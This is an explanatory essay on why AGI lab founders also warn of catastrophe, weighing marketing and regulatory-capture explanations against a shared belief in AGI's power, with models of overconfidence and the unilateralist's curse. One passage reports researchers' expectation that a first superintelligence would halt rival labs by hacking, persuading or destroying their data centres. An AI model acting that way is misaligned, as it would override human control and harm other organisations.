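# Belief in AGI's Power as a Common Cause of Founding AI Companies and Warning of Catastrophe

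## What is the dispute about AI founders who warn of catastrophe?

Several people who founded companies to build artificial general intelligence have also said that it could kill everyone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that. These founders run, or once ran, frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Commentators disagree about why they give these warnings while they keep building AGI. Some think the warnings are a sales pitch or a lobbying strategy. Others think the founders are sincere, and that the same belief about how powerful AGI will be led them both to start the companies and to fear the result.

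The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the chief executives of three AI labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Tanglis and O’Grady, *Generative Influence*, 2026). Signing committed them to very little, because the statement gave no probability or date and proposed no law.

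### The warnings of September 2026

The argument over motives became much louder on 8 September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that this was no marketing stunt. Executives and senior researchers tone their language down for the press, he said, but in private he had heard the same people say they were afraid. Evan Hubinger answered that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts, with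 a third from their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that the more senior employees tend to be the more worried ones. (Senior employees see more of the technology. They also tend to own more of the company, so Marks's remark is of less help than it looks.)

Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic backed him, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the claim as a "doom loop".

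Many readers were seeing the term p(doom) for the first time. It is field slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, put the figure at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk put it as high as 20 percent, and Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things. Hubinger named extinction and set a deadline, whereas Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Axios also pointed out that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash, which would stop them from boarding.

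Hubinger's post drew suspicion because Anthropic was weeks away from its initial public offering, at a valuation that Axios thought could reach $2 trillion. Much of the public took the post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. On 28 September, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares began trading on 19 November, when the company was worth $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

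The warnings did not scare investors away, but nobody knows whether they attracted any, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. The prospectus is especially weak evidence of marketing because, as DMNews noted, securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Coxon, whose post started the dispute, had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

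### The strategic account

According to what can be called the strategic account, lab leaders warn of catastrophe because warnings bring them investment, attention or favourable regulation. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this account and argues against all of them. The versions differ mainly in whom the warnings are meant to influence: buyers and investors, the press, or legislators.

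One argument is that warnings of danger advertise the technology's power to buyers and investors. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies chasing record valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. A technology that powerful could presumably also handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio does not accuse anybody of lying. He argues that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that they are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

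Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives a more specific example. When a lab releases a model, it usually volunteers a system card, a document on the model's training, failures and safety breaches. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI told an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help produce it. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is advertising that money can't buy. The omission is evidence of exaggeration, which most versions of the accusation lack, though carelessness could also explain it.

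Two pieces of evidence seem to count against the claim that the warnings are advertising. Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the advertising they pay for, the companies seem to sell everyday help rather than fear. Fear may appeal to investors even if it doesn't appeal to customers, but then the claim has to be about investors. Coxon also reports that executives soften their language for the press, when they would have reason to make it more alarming if fear sold the product. Her report, however, is one former employee's account of private conversations.

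The version about the press and the public holds that warnings of distant danger distract from present harm. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a long-standing critic of the industry, made this argument to the BBC in the spring of 2026. According to extracts in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said companies point everyone towards a machine that might destroy humanity and away from environmental damage and exploited labour. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, combines this with the advertising version, arguing that doom stories attract press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

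In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour applies the word "criti-hype" to warnings of AI catastrophe. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, a critic who warns that AI will conquer the world accepts and spreads the industry's own estimate of what AI can do. The critic need not be cynical, and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith.

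Warnings of catastrophe could plausibly distract from AI's other harms, because newspapers have limited space. The claim that founders planned this distraction is harder to support, because such a plan had not worked very well. Axios observed that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation.

In the remaining version of the accusation, founders warn legislators of danger to justify rules that shut out rivals. Economists call the outcome regulatory capture, meaning that regulation ends up serving the companies it was supposed to restrain. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). A law requiring labs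 to certify models before release would favor the largest labs, because they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through the process, and most startups and open-source developers do not (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, July 2026).

The charge also comes from the left. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, Atal Ahmadzai argues that corporations are orchestrating a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power structures rather than the public. This version of the strategic account probably makes the strongest claim of any in print, since it requires coordination as well as motive.

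An advantage of the capture version is that outsiders can partly check it by reading what a lab asks for and working out who would be burdened. Sacks proposed a rough test in September 2026, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. He replied that they were free to slow down and should stop asking for an approval regime and an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This is a fair challenge, but it can't cleanly separate self-interest from fear, because a lab that sincerely feared what its rivals might build would also want them restricted.

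The fullest list of incentives to warn of catastrophe comes from Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI education company. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in The Batch, he names the burdens that regulation puts on competitors, investors' interest in anything strong enough to destroy the world, cheap publicity, the chance to play saviour ("mine will be safe!"), and the business of selling compliance services to whoever the new rules cover. Ng also describes a process that involves no calculation. He has watched people make mild remarks about danger, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist, then keep going because they wanted to stay consistent. These people presumably come to believe what they say.

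Ng declares an interest, as a strong supporter of open source. After listing many motives, he concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

### The common-cause account

The rival explanation, the common-cause account, attributes the warnings to belief in AGI's power rather than to an incentive. This is the view that AGI is likely within years or a few decades and would transform the world, for good or ill. On this account, the belief leads the same people both to found labs and to warn of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to remake the world has reason to want a hand in building it and reason to worry about it, while someone who expects a useful product like any other has no special reason to do either. The founders, on this account, had cared about AI for years and expected both nearly unlimited gains and nearly unlimited damage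 from it before they had companies, investors or lawyers.

The account explains something that puzzled many people in September 2026. Sean Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* records some of the reactions to Coxon's post. Some readers explained the post by publicity and share prices. Others thought nobody could really believe that AI might kill everyone, because anyone who did would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Goedecke answers that many AI researchers do believe it, and that people have been writing about it since the mid-2000s, when there was no frontier lab to promote.

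Alexander goes further and calls every version of the strategic account "clearly false", for three reasons. First, experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Second, the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in Amodei's case as early as 2013. Third, Alexander says the warnings would be incredibly dumb as corporate plots.

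Alexander also cites the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind current AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public in 2023, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, which became true only when Hinton left Google in 2023. Three people are a tiny sample, but LeCun's example shows that owning an AI company does not by itself make a person talk about extinction.

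Alexander's evidence is strong against the idea that the labs invented the fear, but much weaker against the idea that they now find it useful. Academics' answers to a 2024 survey cannot explain why a company let a senior employee say the same thing in public a few weeks before it sold shares. Serazio and Seymour could accept nearly every fact on Alexander's list without giving up their arguments, so "clearly false" is too strong.

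### Four questions in one

The two sides agree on a lot but still argue, often because they are answering different questions. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof will not last the winter. The homeowner might have four questions, and the same four arise when a founder says that AI could kill everyone.

1. Does the speaker believe the warning?
2. Does the warning benefit the speaker?
3. Is the benefit the reason the speaker gave it?
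4. Is the warning true?

The first question is about sincerity, which here means that the speaker believes the warning, whether or not it is true and whether or not the speaker gains from it. The roofer stands to gain but may still be sincere, and the roof may also be about to fall in.

Coxon's claim that this was no marketing stunt is about belief and motive. Serazio's reply, that real risks and a trillion-dollar share sale are not mutually exclusive, is about who benefits, so it does not contradict Coxon. Seymour accepts that the belief is sincere but argues that it is false, because a language model has only the purposes its designers built in and no goals of its own that could turn against anyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, likewise holds that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent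 AI. Neither objection depends on whether Hubinger is sincere.

The question about motive is the hardest of the four because answering it requires knowing whether Hubinger would have written the same post if Anthropic had had no shares to sell. The answer can also be a matter of degree, since money may affect when and how bluntly a person speaks without changing what they believe. Seymour asks why a senior employee would make what he calls an "officially sanctioned, even approved" statement of this kind, which raises separate questions about Hubinger's motive and Anthropic's. Hubinger could have spoken simply out of fear, while Anthropic kept quiet because the publicity did no harm.

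Most people cannot check for themselves whether the warnings are true, so they judge the motives of those who give them. Lab staff work with models that the public has not seen. Axios thought it reckless not to take the staff seriously, but it still called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

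## How can one belief lead the same people to build AGI and to fear it?

The common-cause account starts from the idea that AI powerful enough to do great good could also do great harm. A machine that could do most intellectual work could help to design a vaccine, and much of the same knowledge would help to design a pathogen. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they described the possible benefits of human-level AI as hard to fathom, and found it "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" (OpenAI, 2015). In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's founders gave a similar reason for starting their company. They expected AI to matter about as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well.

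Fearing AGI takes two beliefs: that it will be powerful, and that nobody knows how to control a very capable AI. A large dam is powerful too, but engineers know how to keep it standing. Anthropic makes the claim about control outright and explains it with a chess analogy. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's, and people supervising a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position. Anthropic adds that fast progress could be dangerous whatever the AI's goals, because it could upset employment and the balance of power between countries, which would make careful work harder just when it mattered most.

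Anyone who accepts this much has a reason to warn people, but not yet a reason to found a company. Most people who fear a virus do not open a laboratory to grow it, and those who do usually think their work will help stop it. The founders of AI labs needed further beliefs of this kind, and they wrote most of them down.

### The premises that turn fear into founding

**Someone will build it anyway.** In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen regardless, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' correspondence that came out through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI later made the same argument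 in public. Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, quotes its two reasons for building superintelligence: it would lead to a much better world, and stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the gains are so large, the cost falls every year and more and more groups are trying. Dai's cynical translation of the second reason is that superintelligence will make somebody a ton of money, so it might as well be OpenAI. (Dai does not think that most of the staff are there to get rich.)

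In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger described the heads of the labs as scared and desperate for something to defuse the race, but generally convinced that nothing can. He thinks they are mistaken. Training advanced AI takes enormous numbers of chips and the energy to run them, and the race cannot continue at its present pace without them. Nobody knows whether governments would agree to restrict access to chips and energy. Still, Altman's "almost definitely not" was a strong conclusion in 2015, before any government had seriously tried such limits.

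Even if AGI is inevitable, one more well-funded lab might bring it years earlier, and safety researchers would have wanted those years. People can also sincerely believe that AGI is inevitable and be wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, retell the story of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

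The feared rival has also changed since 2015, when it was Google. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), an online supplement to their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares report that AI engineers now tend to say that China would build it first. The two writers consider this a rationalisation, since people who truly dreaded both outcomes would at least mention a treaty. Their point about the treaty is fair, but the change of rival is weaker evidence, because the serious competitors really did change in those ten years.

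**It matters who is in front.** OpenAI's founding statement said that, once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. The reasoning is clearest for people who expect a hard takeoff, in which an AI that can improve itself gets better at doing so and very quickly leaves every competitor behind. Goedecke describes this as a race with no draws, in which second place is worth nothing.

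Anthropic makes a more modest argument that does not require winning. The company says safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, for several reasons. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expects will require large models. By this argument, a lab has to stay near the front of the field, which is so expensive that the lab also has to sell products.

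The obvious objection to starting another AI company is that it speeds up the race. Anthropic acknowledges in its document that rapid progress may set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy systems they should not trust. It calls the trade-off difficult and, as evidence of its restraint, says it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public at first. Matuschak, in published notes on the document, finds this "awfully unpersuasive" because the document doesn't discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees will all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and a company that expects to resist that pressure should explain how. The document also doesn't explain how Anthropic's actions will affect other labs. Later events favor Matuschak's view, since Anthropic went on to release models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that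 it described as advancing the frontier.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, gave a similar warning in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but went on publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by giving Google free help. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla so that it could afford to compete, rather than stopping its work.

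**We would be more careful than the others.** The previous premise gives no reason to start a lab without this one, because it makes no difference which of two equally careless companies wins. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", according to emails that OpenAI later published. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, stated the premise most boldly in a January 2018 email to Musk. "We believe we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", he wrote, at least in broad strokes and within three years.

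Five years later Anthropic, whose founders included people who had worked at OpenAI in that period, wrote that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, so Brockman's forecast was wrong. It may also have reflected more than his beliefs, since Musk was OpenAI's main hope for money and had threatened earlier that day to cut his involvement to almost nothing.

This premise is doubtful because each founder holds it about a different company. OpenAI's founders worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". By September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were telling Musk that the company structure he wanted would let him become the dictator. Musk had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, but he fell out with OpenAI and started a rival, xAI (Fortune, 2023). According to Hagy (2023), Musk and Altman are racing each other to build a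 superintelligence that shares human interests because they agree that AI could wipe out humanity. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. At most one of these labs can be the most careful, so most of the founders who thought theirs was were mistaken.

**A safe AGI could prevent a dangerous one.** As Goedecke explains it, the basic premise is that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it. He says many researchers expect the first true superintelligence to immediately stop all other AI research by hacking the other labs, persuading them or destroying their data centres. Anyone who believes this and thinks they can build a safe superintelligence has a reason to work on it day and night.

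OpenAI's early documents contain a gentler version of this argument. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker, saying that if many AIs had about the same capabilities "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This was one of OpenAI's reasons for giving its research away. Two months earlier, a correspondent whose name is redacted had told Musk that openness might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever conceded much of this in his reply. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and takeoff is fast, publishing everything makes things easier for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI.

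Many roughly equal AIs can check each other only if none pulls far ahead, but believers in a hard takeoff expect one to do so. A single AI that could shut down every rival would solve that problem, but whoever controlled it would have the dictatorship that OpenAI's founders said they wanted to avoid. Expecting such an AI also makes the race worse, because a lab that thinks the winner will destroy its work has a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic's document instead describes the company's hope of finding safe training methods that other labs will copy, a less dramatic plan that depends on those labs' cooperation.

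### Four people with different estimates

A small model can illustrate how the belief and these premises fit together, though nobody has measured the numbers. Let *a* be a person's estimate of the chance that AGI comes soon, and *p* the chance they give to catastrophe if it does. Then *a* × *p* is the chance that AGI comes soon and causes a catastrophe, and *a* × (1 − *p*) is the chance that it comes soon and goes well. Suppose that people warn the public if *a* × *p* is at least 0.05, and found a lab if *a* × (1 − *p*) is at least 0.5.

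| Person | *a* | *p* | *a* × *p* | *a* × (1 − *p*) | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | Warns and founds a lab |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.04 | Only warns |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.799 | Only founds a lab |
| Dan | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Neither |

Ada and Dan agree about how dangerous AGI would be if it came, and differ only over whether it is coming. They illustrate the common-cause account because raising Dan's *a* from 0.02 to 0.8 gives him the same beliefs as Ada, and he starts to warn and to build at the same time.

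The model also implies a minimum strength for the belief. The two products add up to *a*, so clearing both thresholds requires an *a* of at least 0.55. People who give AGI soon a lower probability may still warn, but they will not do both. For someone at Ada's level of 0.8, doing both requires a *p* between about 0.06 and 0.375. Many of the public p(doom) figures from people in the industry fall in that range, but this is weak support for the model because other thresholds would have given a different range.

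The builders are therefore the most hopeful of the believers. Suppose ten people all think there is an 80 percent chance of AGI soon, but their estimates of catastrophe are spread evenly, at 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent. Their average estimate is 50 percent. If only the four at 35 percent or below start labs, the founders' average is 20 percent. In this example the gap is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who starts labs rather than from how running a lab changes their views.

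Yudkowsky and Soares believe that this is roughly what happened. They write that people in 2015 did worry that aligning a superintelligence might be truly difficult, and that "None of them founded OpenAI". In their account, the founders had seen the arguments for danger and managed to convince themselves that things would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know the founders had seen the arguments because they spoke to many of them beforehand. They are hardly neutral, since they belong to the gloomy group, and "managed to convince themselves" assumes that this group was right, but the sorting they describe would occur whichever group was right.

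### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is money. A founder who expects to become very rich may go ahead even if the chance of success is much lower than 0.5. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who thinks that everyone will probably die, that one person's work hardly changes the odds, and that the salary is excellent in the meantime. They think this explanation is overdone for most labs, though Krueger also lists the desire to make tons of money among the motives he sees. The model also omits ambition and curiosity. Musk said in June 2025 that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, and that even if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. The model also leaves out the people Krueger mentions who want AI to replace humanity and would not count that as a catastrophe.

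Less obviously, the model also omits the effect of a person's own lab on *p*. It lets Ada found a lab because AGI will probably go well, but the four premises are about whether AGI will go *better* with her lab than without it. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if she enters and 25 percent if she stays out. With *a* at 0.8, her lab lowers the overall risk by four percentage points, which is a very large benefit for one company to provide. If other labs speed up in response, and the true figure with her lab is 30 percent, she has raised the risk by four points instead. Ada and her critics could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether founding her lab does good or harm.

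Once this effect is included, a pessimist can also have a reason to build. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 70 percent and thinks a careful lab could lower it to 60 would, by their own estimate, do more good than Ada by founding one. In the original model, that person would never found a lab. Anthropic's published views allow for this position. It describes scenarios ranging from one where existing safety methods nearly suffice to one where safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and says that in the last case its job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. It also admits that the worst scenarios might look like the good ones until very powerful systems exist, which would make it hard to sound the alarm in time.

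A founder who acts on the four premises need not be hopeful about AGI but does have to be hopeful about their own lab, and there is research on how people become too hopeful about that.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues study situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everybody. They find that such actions will happen too often, even if everyone involved is altruistic and unbiased. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

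Suppose a project has a negative true value, so it would be better if nobody did it. Each of *N* people estimates the value with some random error and goes ahead if their estimate is positive. If each person has a probability *q* of wrongly getting a positive estimate, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people and over 80 percent with ten. The project can go ahead even if the group's average estimate is accurate, because it takes only the most optimistic member to start it.

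Auctions have the same structure. The bidder who most overestimates an oil field tends to win it and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Sensible bidders respond by bidding less than they think the field is worth. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could act alone make a similar adjustment by asking what the project is probably worth given that everyone else who could do it has declined. In one version of their model, members of a group of four should act only if they estimate the project's value at more than one standard deviation above zero. They also suggest that people could vote, or follow existing laws and institutions, and continue to disagree in private.

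The decision to build AGI seems to fit the paper's description well, because several groups could build it, everyone would bear the consequences, and the groups disagree about its value. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to carry out a project could be skewed, since some people are unable only because they judged the project a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among the heads of today's AI labs would have this defect, because the people who thought in 2015 that nobody should build AGI don't have labs.

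But the model assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out, and every lab founder denies that. Their case for building AGI themselves is that AGI from a careful lab is worth more than AGI from a careless one. The model also treats the founders' errors as independent, although they read the same books and in several cases worked in the same building. Finally, it treats founding a lab as a single act that one person does for everyone, but once DeepMind existed, OpenAI's founders had to decide whether a second lab would improve matters.

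These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to AI. But I would not say they remove the curse, because a founder's belief in being more careful than the rest is itself an estimate with some error. Among people who consider starting a safer lab, those who most overrate their own carefulness are more likely than the others to start one.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more general reply, that acting alone has mostly been a good thing, and draws on a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues grant that history might not have gone better if people had always deferred to the group. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. The record of mavericks is also a poor guide to a project whose failure could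 be permanent. Thomas Austin expected little harm when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, and although he was wrong, the country's farming survived.

### Optimistic entrants

Economists have long known that people who start businesses are confident. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs and found that 81 percent rated their own chance of success at 70 percent or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 percent gave odds that high to a similar business run by someone else.

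Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, used a laboratory experiment to test whether confidence causes people to enter markets, which a survey cannot show. In each round, groups of roughly a dozen or more players decided, without talking, whether to enter a market with a stated capacity of two, four, six or eight firms. Staying out earned nothing. The best-ranked entrants, up to the capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of four, nine entrants would break even as a group, because five losses of $10 cancel the $50 prize. With ten entrants, the group would lose $10 overall.

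In some rounds the experimenters assigned players' ranks at random. In others they based rank on scores in a quiz or a set of puzzles, which the players took only after making all their entry decisions. More people entered when rank depended on skill, and the entrants earned less as a result. For half of the sessions, recruiters had told volunteers in advance that skill at trivia would affect their pay, which attracted people who thought they were good at it. Excess entry was much greater in those sessions, and in their skill rounds the entrants as a group typically lost money. The players forecast fairly accurately how many others would enter, so they had not overlooked the competition. Many expected the average entrant to lose money but still expected to make money themselves.

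Camerer and Lovallo call the mistake reference group neglect. The volunteers knew they were good at trivia but forgot that everybody else in the room had come for the same reason. A founder who reasons "I take the danger seriously, so my lab will be safer than theirs" may be making this mistake, because the founders of several rival labs took it seriously too. The analogy is imperfect because the players risked ten dollars of their own, while an AI founder who is wrong may impose the loss on everyone else, and because knowledge of sports trivia is much easier to check than carefulness with AGI.

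Rational people can become overconfident in this way just by starting from different opinions, as Van den Steen (2004) shows in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*. Suppose there are three ways to make an AI safe, each with a true 30 percent chance of working, and a researcher rates them at 20, 30 and 40 percent. The researcher will choose the one rated 40 and so be too optimistic about it. Another researcher with different opinions will pick another approach and be just as overoptimistic about that one. Each will think the other is using an inferior method. Van den Steen's earlier paper *Skill or Luck?* uses similar reasoning to explain why each member of a group might think they are the best, and why people overestimate their control over outcomes.

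This is uncomfortably close to the history of AI labs, where each new group of founders left or opposed the last one over how to build AGI safely. It also means that a founder's sincere confidence in their own safety plan is weaker evidence than the same confidence from someone who was not choosing between plans.

Grieco and Hogarth disagree that overconfidence explains why too many people enter markets. They suggest that people like uncertain bets in fields they know well, and report an experiment in which this preference accounted for entry and overconfidence played no part. On that explanation, AI researchers would found AI labs because they know AI well, without thinking themselves better than anyone else. This may well be true of some of them. It does not fit the founders' letters very well, since those are full of comparisons with Google and DeepMind, but letters written to raise money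 would contain such comparisons either way.

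## Why can a warning not show by itself whether it is sincere?

A founder might warn in public that AGI could kill everyone because they believe it, or because they don't but want investors to think the product is powerful. Both warnings could use the same words, so a listener needs some other fact that would differ between the two cases, and the obvious candidates are less helpful than they look.

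### What causes what

In the common-cause account, belief in AGI's power leads some people to found labs and some people to warn of catastrophe, and neither causes the other. But founding a lab also gives a person a financial interest in what the public thinks of AI, and that interest may lead them to warn too.

Most of the dispute is about how founders' interest in their companies affects their warnings. According to the strategic account, interest makes founders warn more, and this explains most of the warnings. In the purest version of the common-cause account, interest has no effect on the warnings. Interest could instead make founders warn less, because they have a company to protect.

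The reasoning behind a common cause is familiar from the weather. Storms often follow a fall in the mercury of a barometer, but barometers don't cause storms. A drop in air pressure causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a general principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out. If two kinds of event happen together more often than chance would produce, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier cause in common. Take that cause into account and the connection between them disappears. With *F* for founding, *W* for warning and *B* for belief, the principle requires that

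P(*F* and *W*) > P(*F*) × P(*W*), but P(*F* and *W* | *B*) = P(*F* | *B*) × P(*W* | *B*).

The vertical bar means "among people who have the belief". The second equation must also hold among people who lack it, and the belief must make both founding and warning more likely. In Reichenbach's terms, belief "screens off" founding from warning. Similarly, once you know the air pressure has dropped, a broken barometer doesn't make a storm any less likely.

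### A count of 1,000 technologists

An invented example shows how large a gap a common cause can produce. Out of 1,000 technologists, 100 believe in AGI's power. Of the believers, 30 percent found labs and 70 percent warn the public. The two decisions are independent, so a believer who founds a lab is as likely to warn as one who doesn't. Of the other 900, 1 percent found labs and 5 percent warn, again independently. The table includes fractions of a person because its counts are averages.

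| Group | Founders | Founders who warn | Non-founders | Non-founders who warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 believers | 30 | 21 | 70 | 49 |
| 900 others | 9 | 0.45 | 891 | 44.55 |
| All 1,000 | 39 | 21.45 | 961 | 93.55 |

In this population, about 55 percent of founders warn (21.45 out of 39), compared with about 10 percent of everyone else (93.55 out of 961). Founding a lab changed nobody's warnings, but a journalist who knew only who had founded a lab and who had warned could naturally conclude that owning a lab makes people warn.

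The gap disappears if the journalist compares people with the same belief. Among believers, 70 percent of both founders and non-founders warn. Among the others, 5 percent of both groups do. Founders warn more often overall because 30 of the 39 are believers, compared with only 70 of the 961 non-founders.

Suppose that financial interest does matter, and that owning a lab makes believers less likely to warn, so that only half of the 30 believing founders do. About 40 percent of all founders would still warn, four times the rate among everyone else. If owning a lab instead made believers more likely to warn, and 90 percent of them did, about 70 percent of all founders would warn. Founders would warn more than other people in either case, so that fact alone does not show whether money makes them more or less likely to warn.

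The count is also too simple because it treats founding and warning as independent among believers. The gloomiest believers probably warn without founding companies, like Ben in the earlier example of four people, and that would make the gap smaller.

### Why belief is hard to observe

Comparing people with the same belief would be an excellent test if anyone could carry it out. But the best public evidence of what people believe about AGI is usually what they say about it, and the purpose of the test is to find out whether they mean what they say. Founding a lab is also evidence of belief, but using it would be just as circular.

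A researcher could look for other evidence of belief, such as old blog posts or answers to an anonymous survey, but this will misclassify some people and can distort the comparison between founders and non-founders. Suppose that the researcher's method correctly identifies 80 percent of the believers in the count and mistakes 10 percent of the others for believers. The group labelled "believers" then contains 80 people who are believers and 90 who are not. In that group, about 68 percent of the founders warn, against 30 percent of the non-founders. Even with a fairly good method for comparing people with similar beliefs, the researcher still finds a large gap, which critics might be tempted to attribute to money although owning a lab did nothing to create it.

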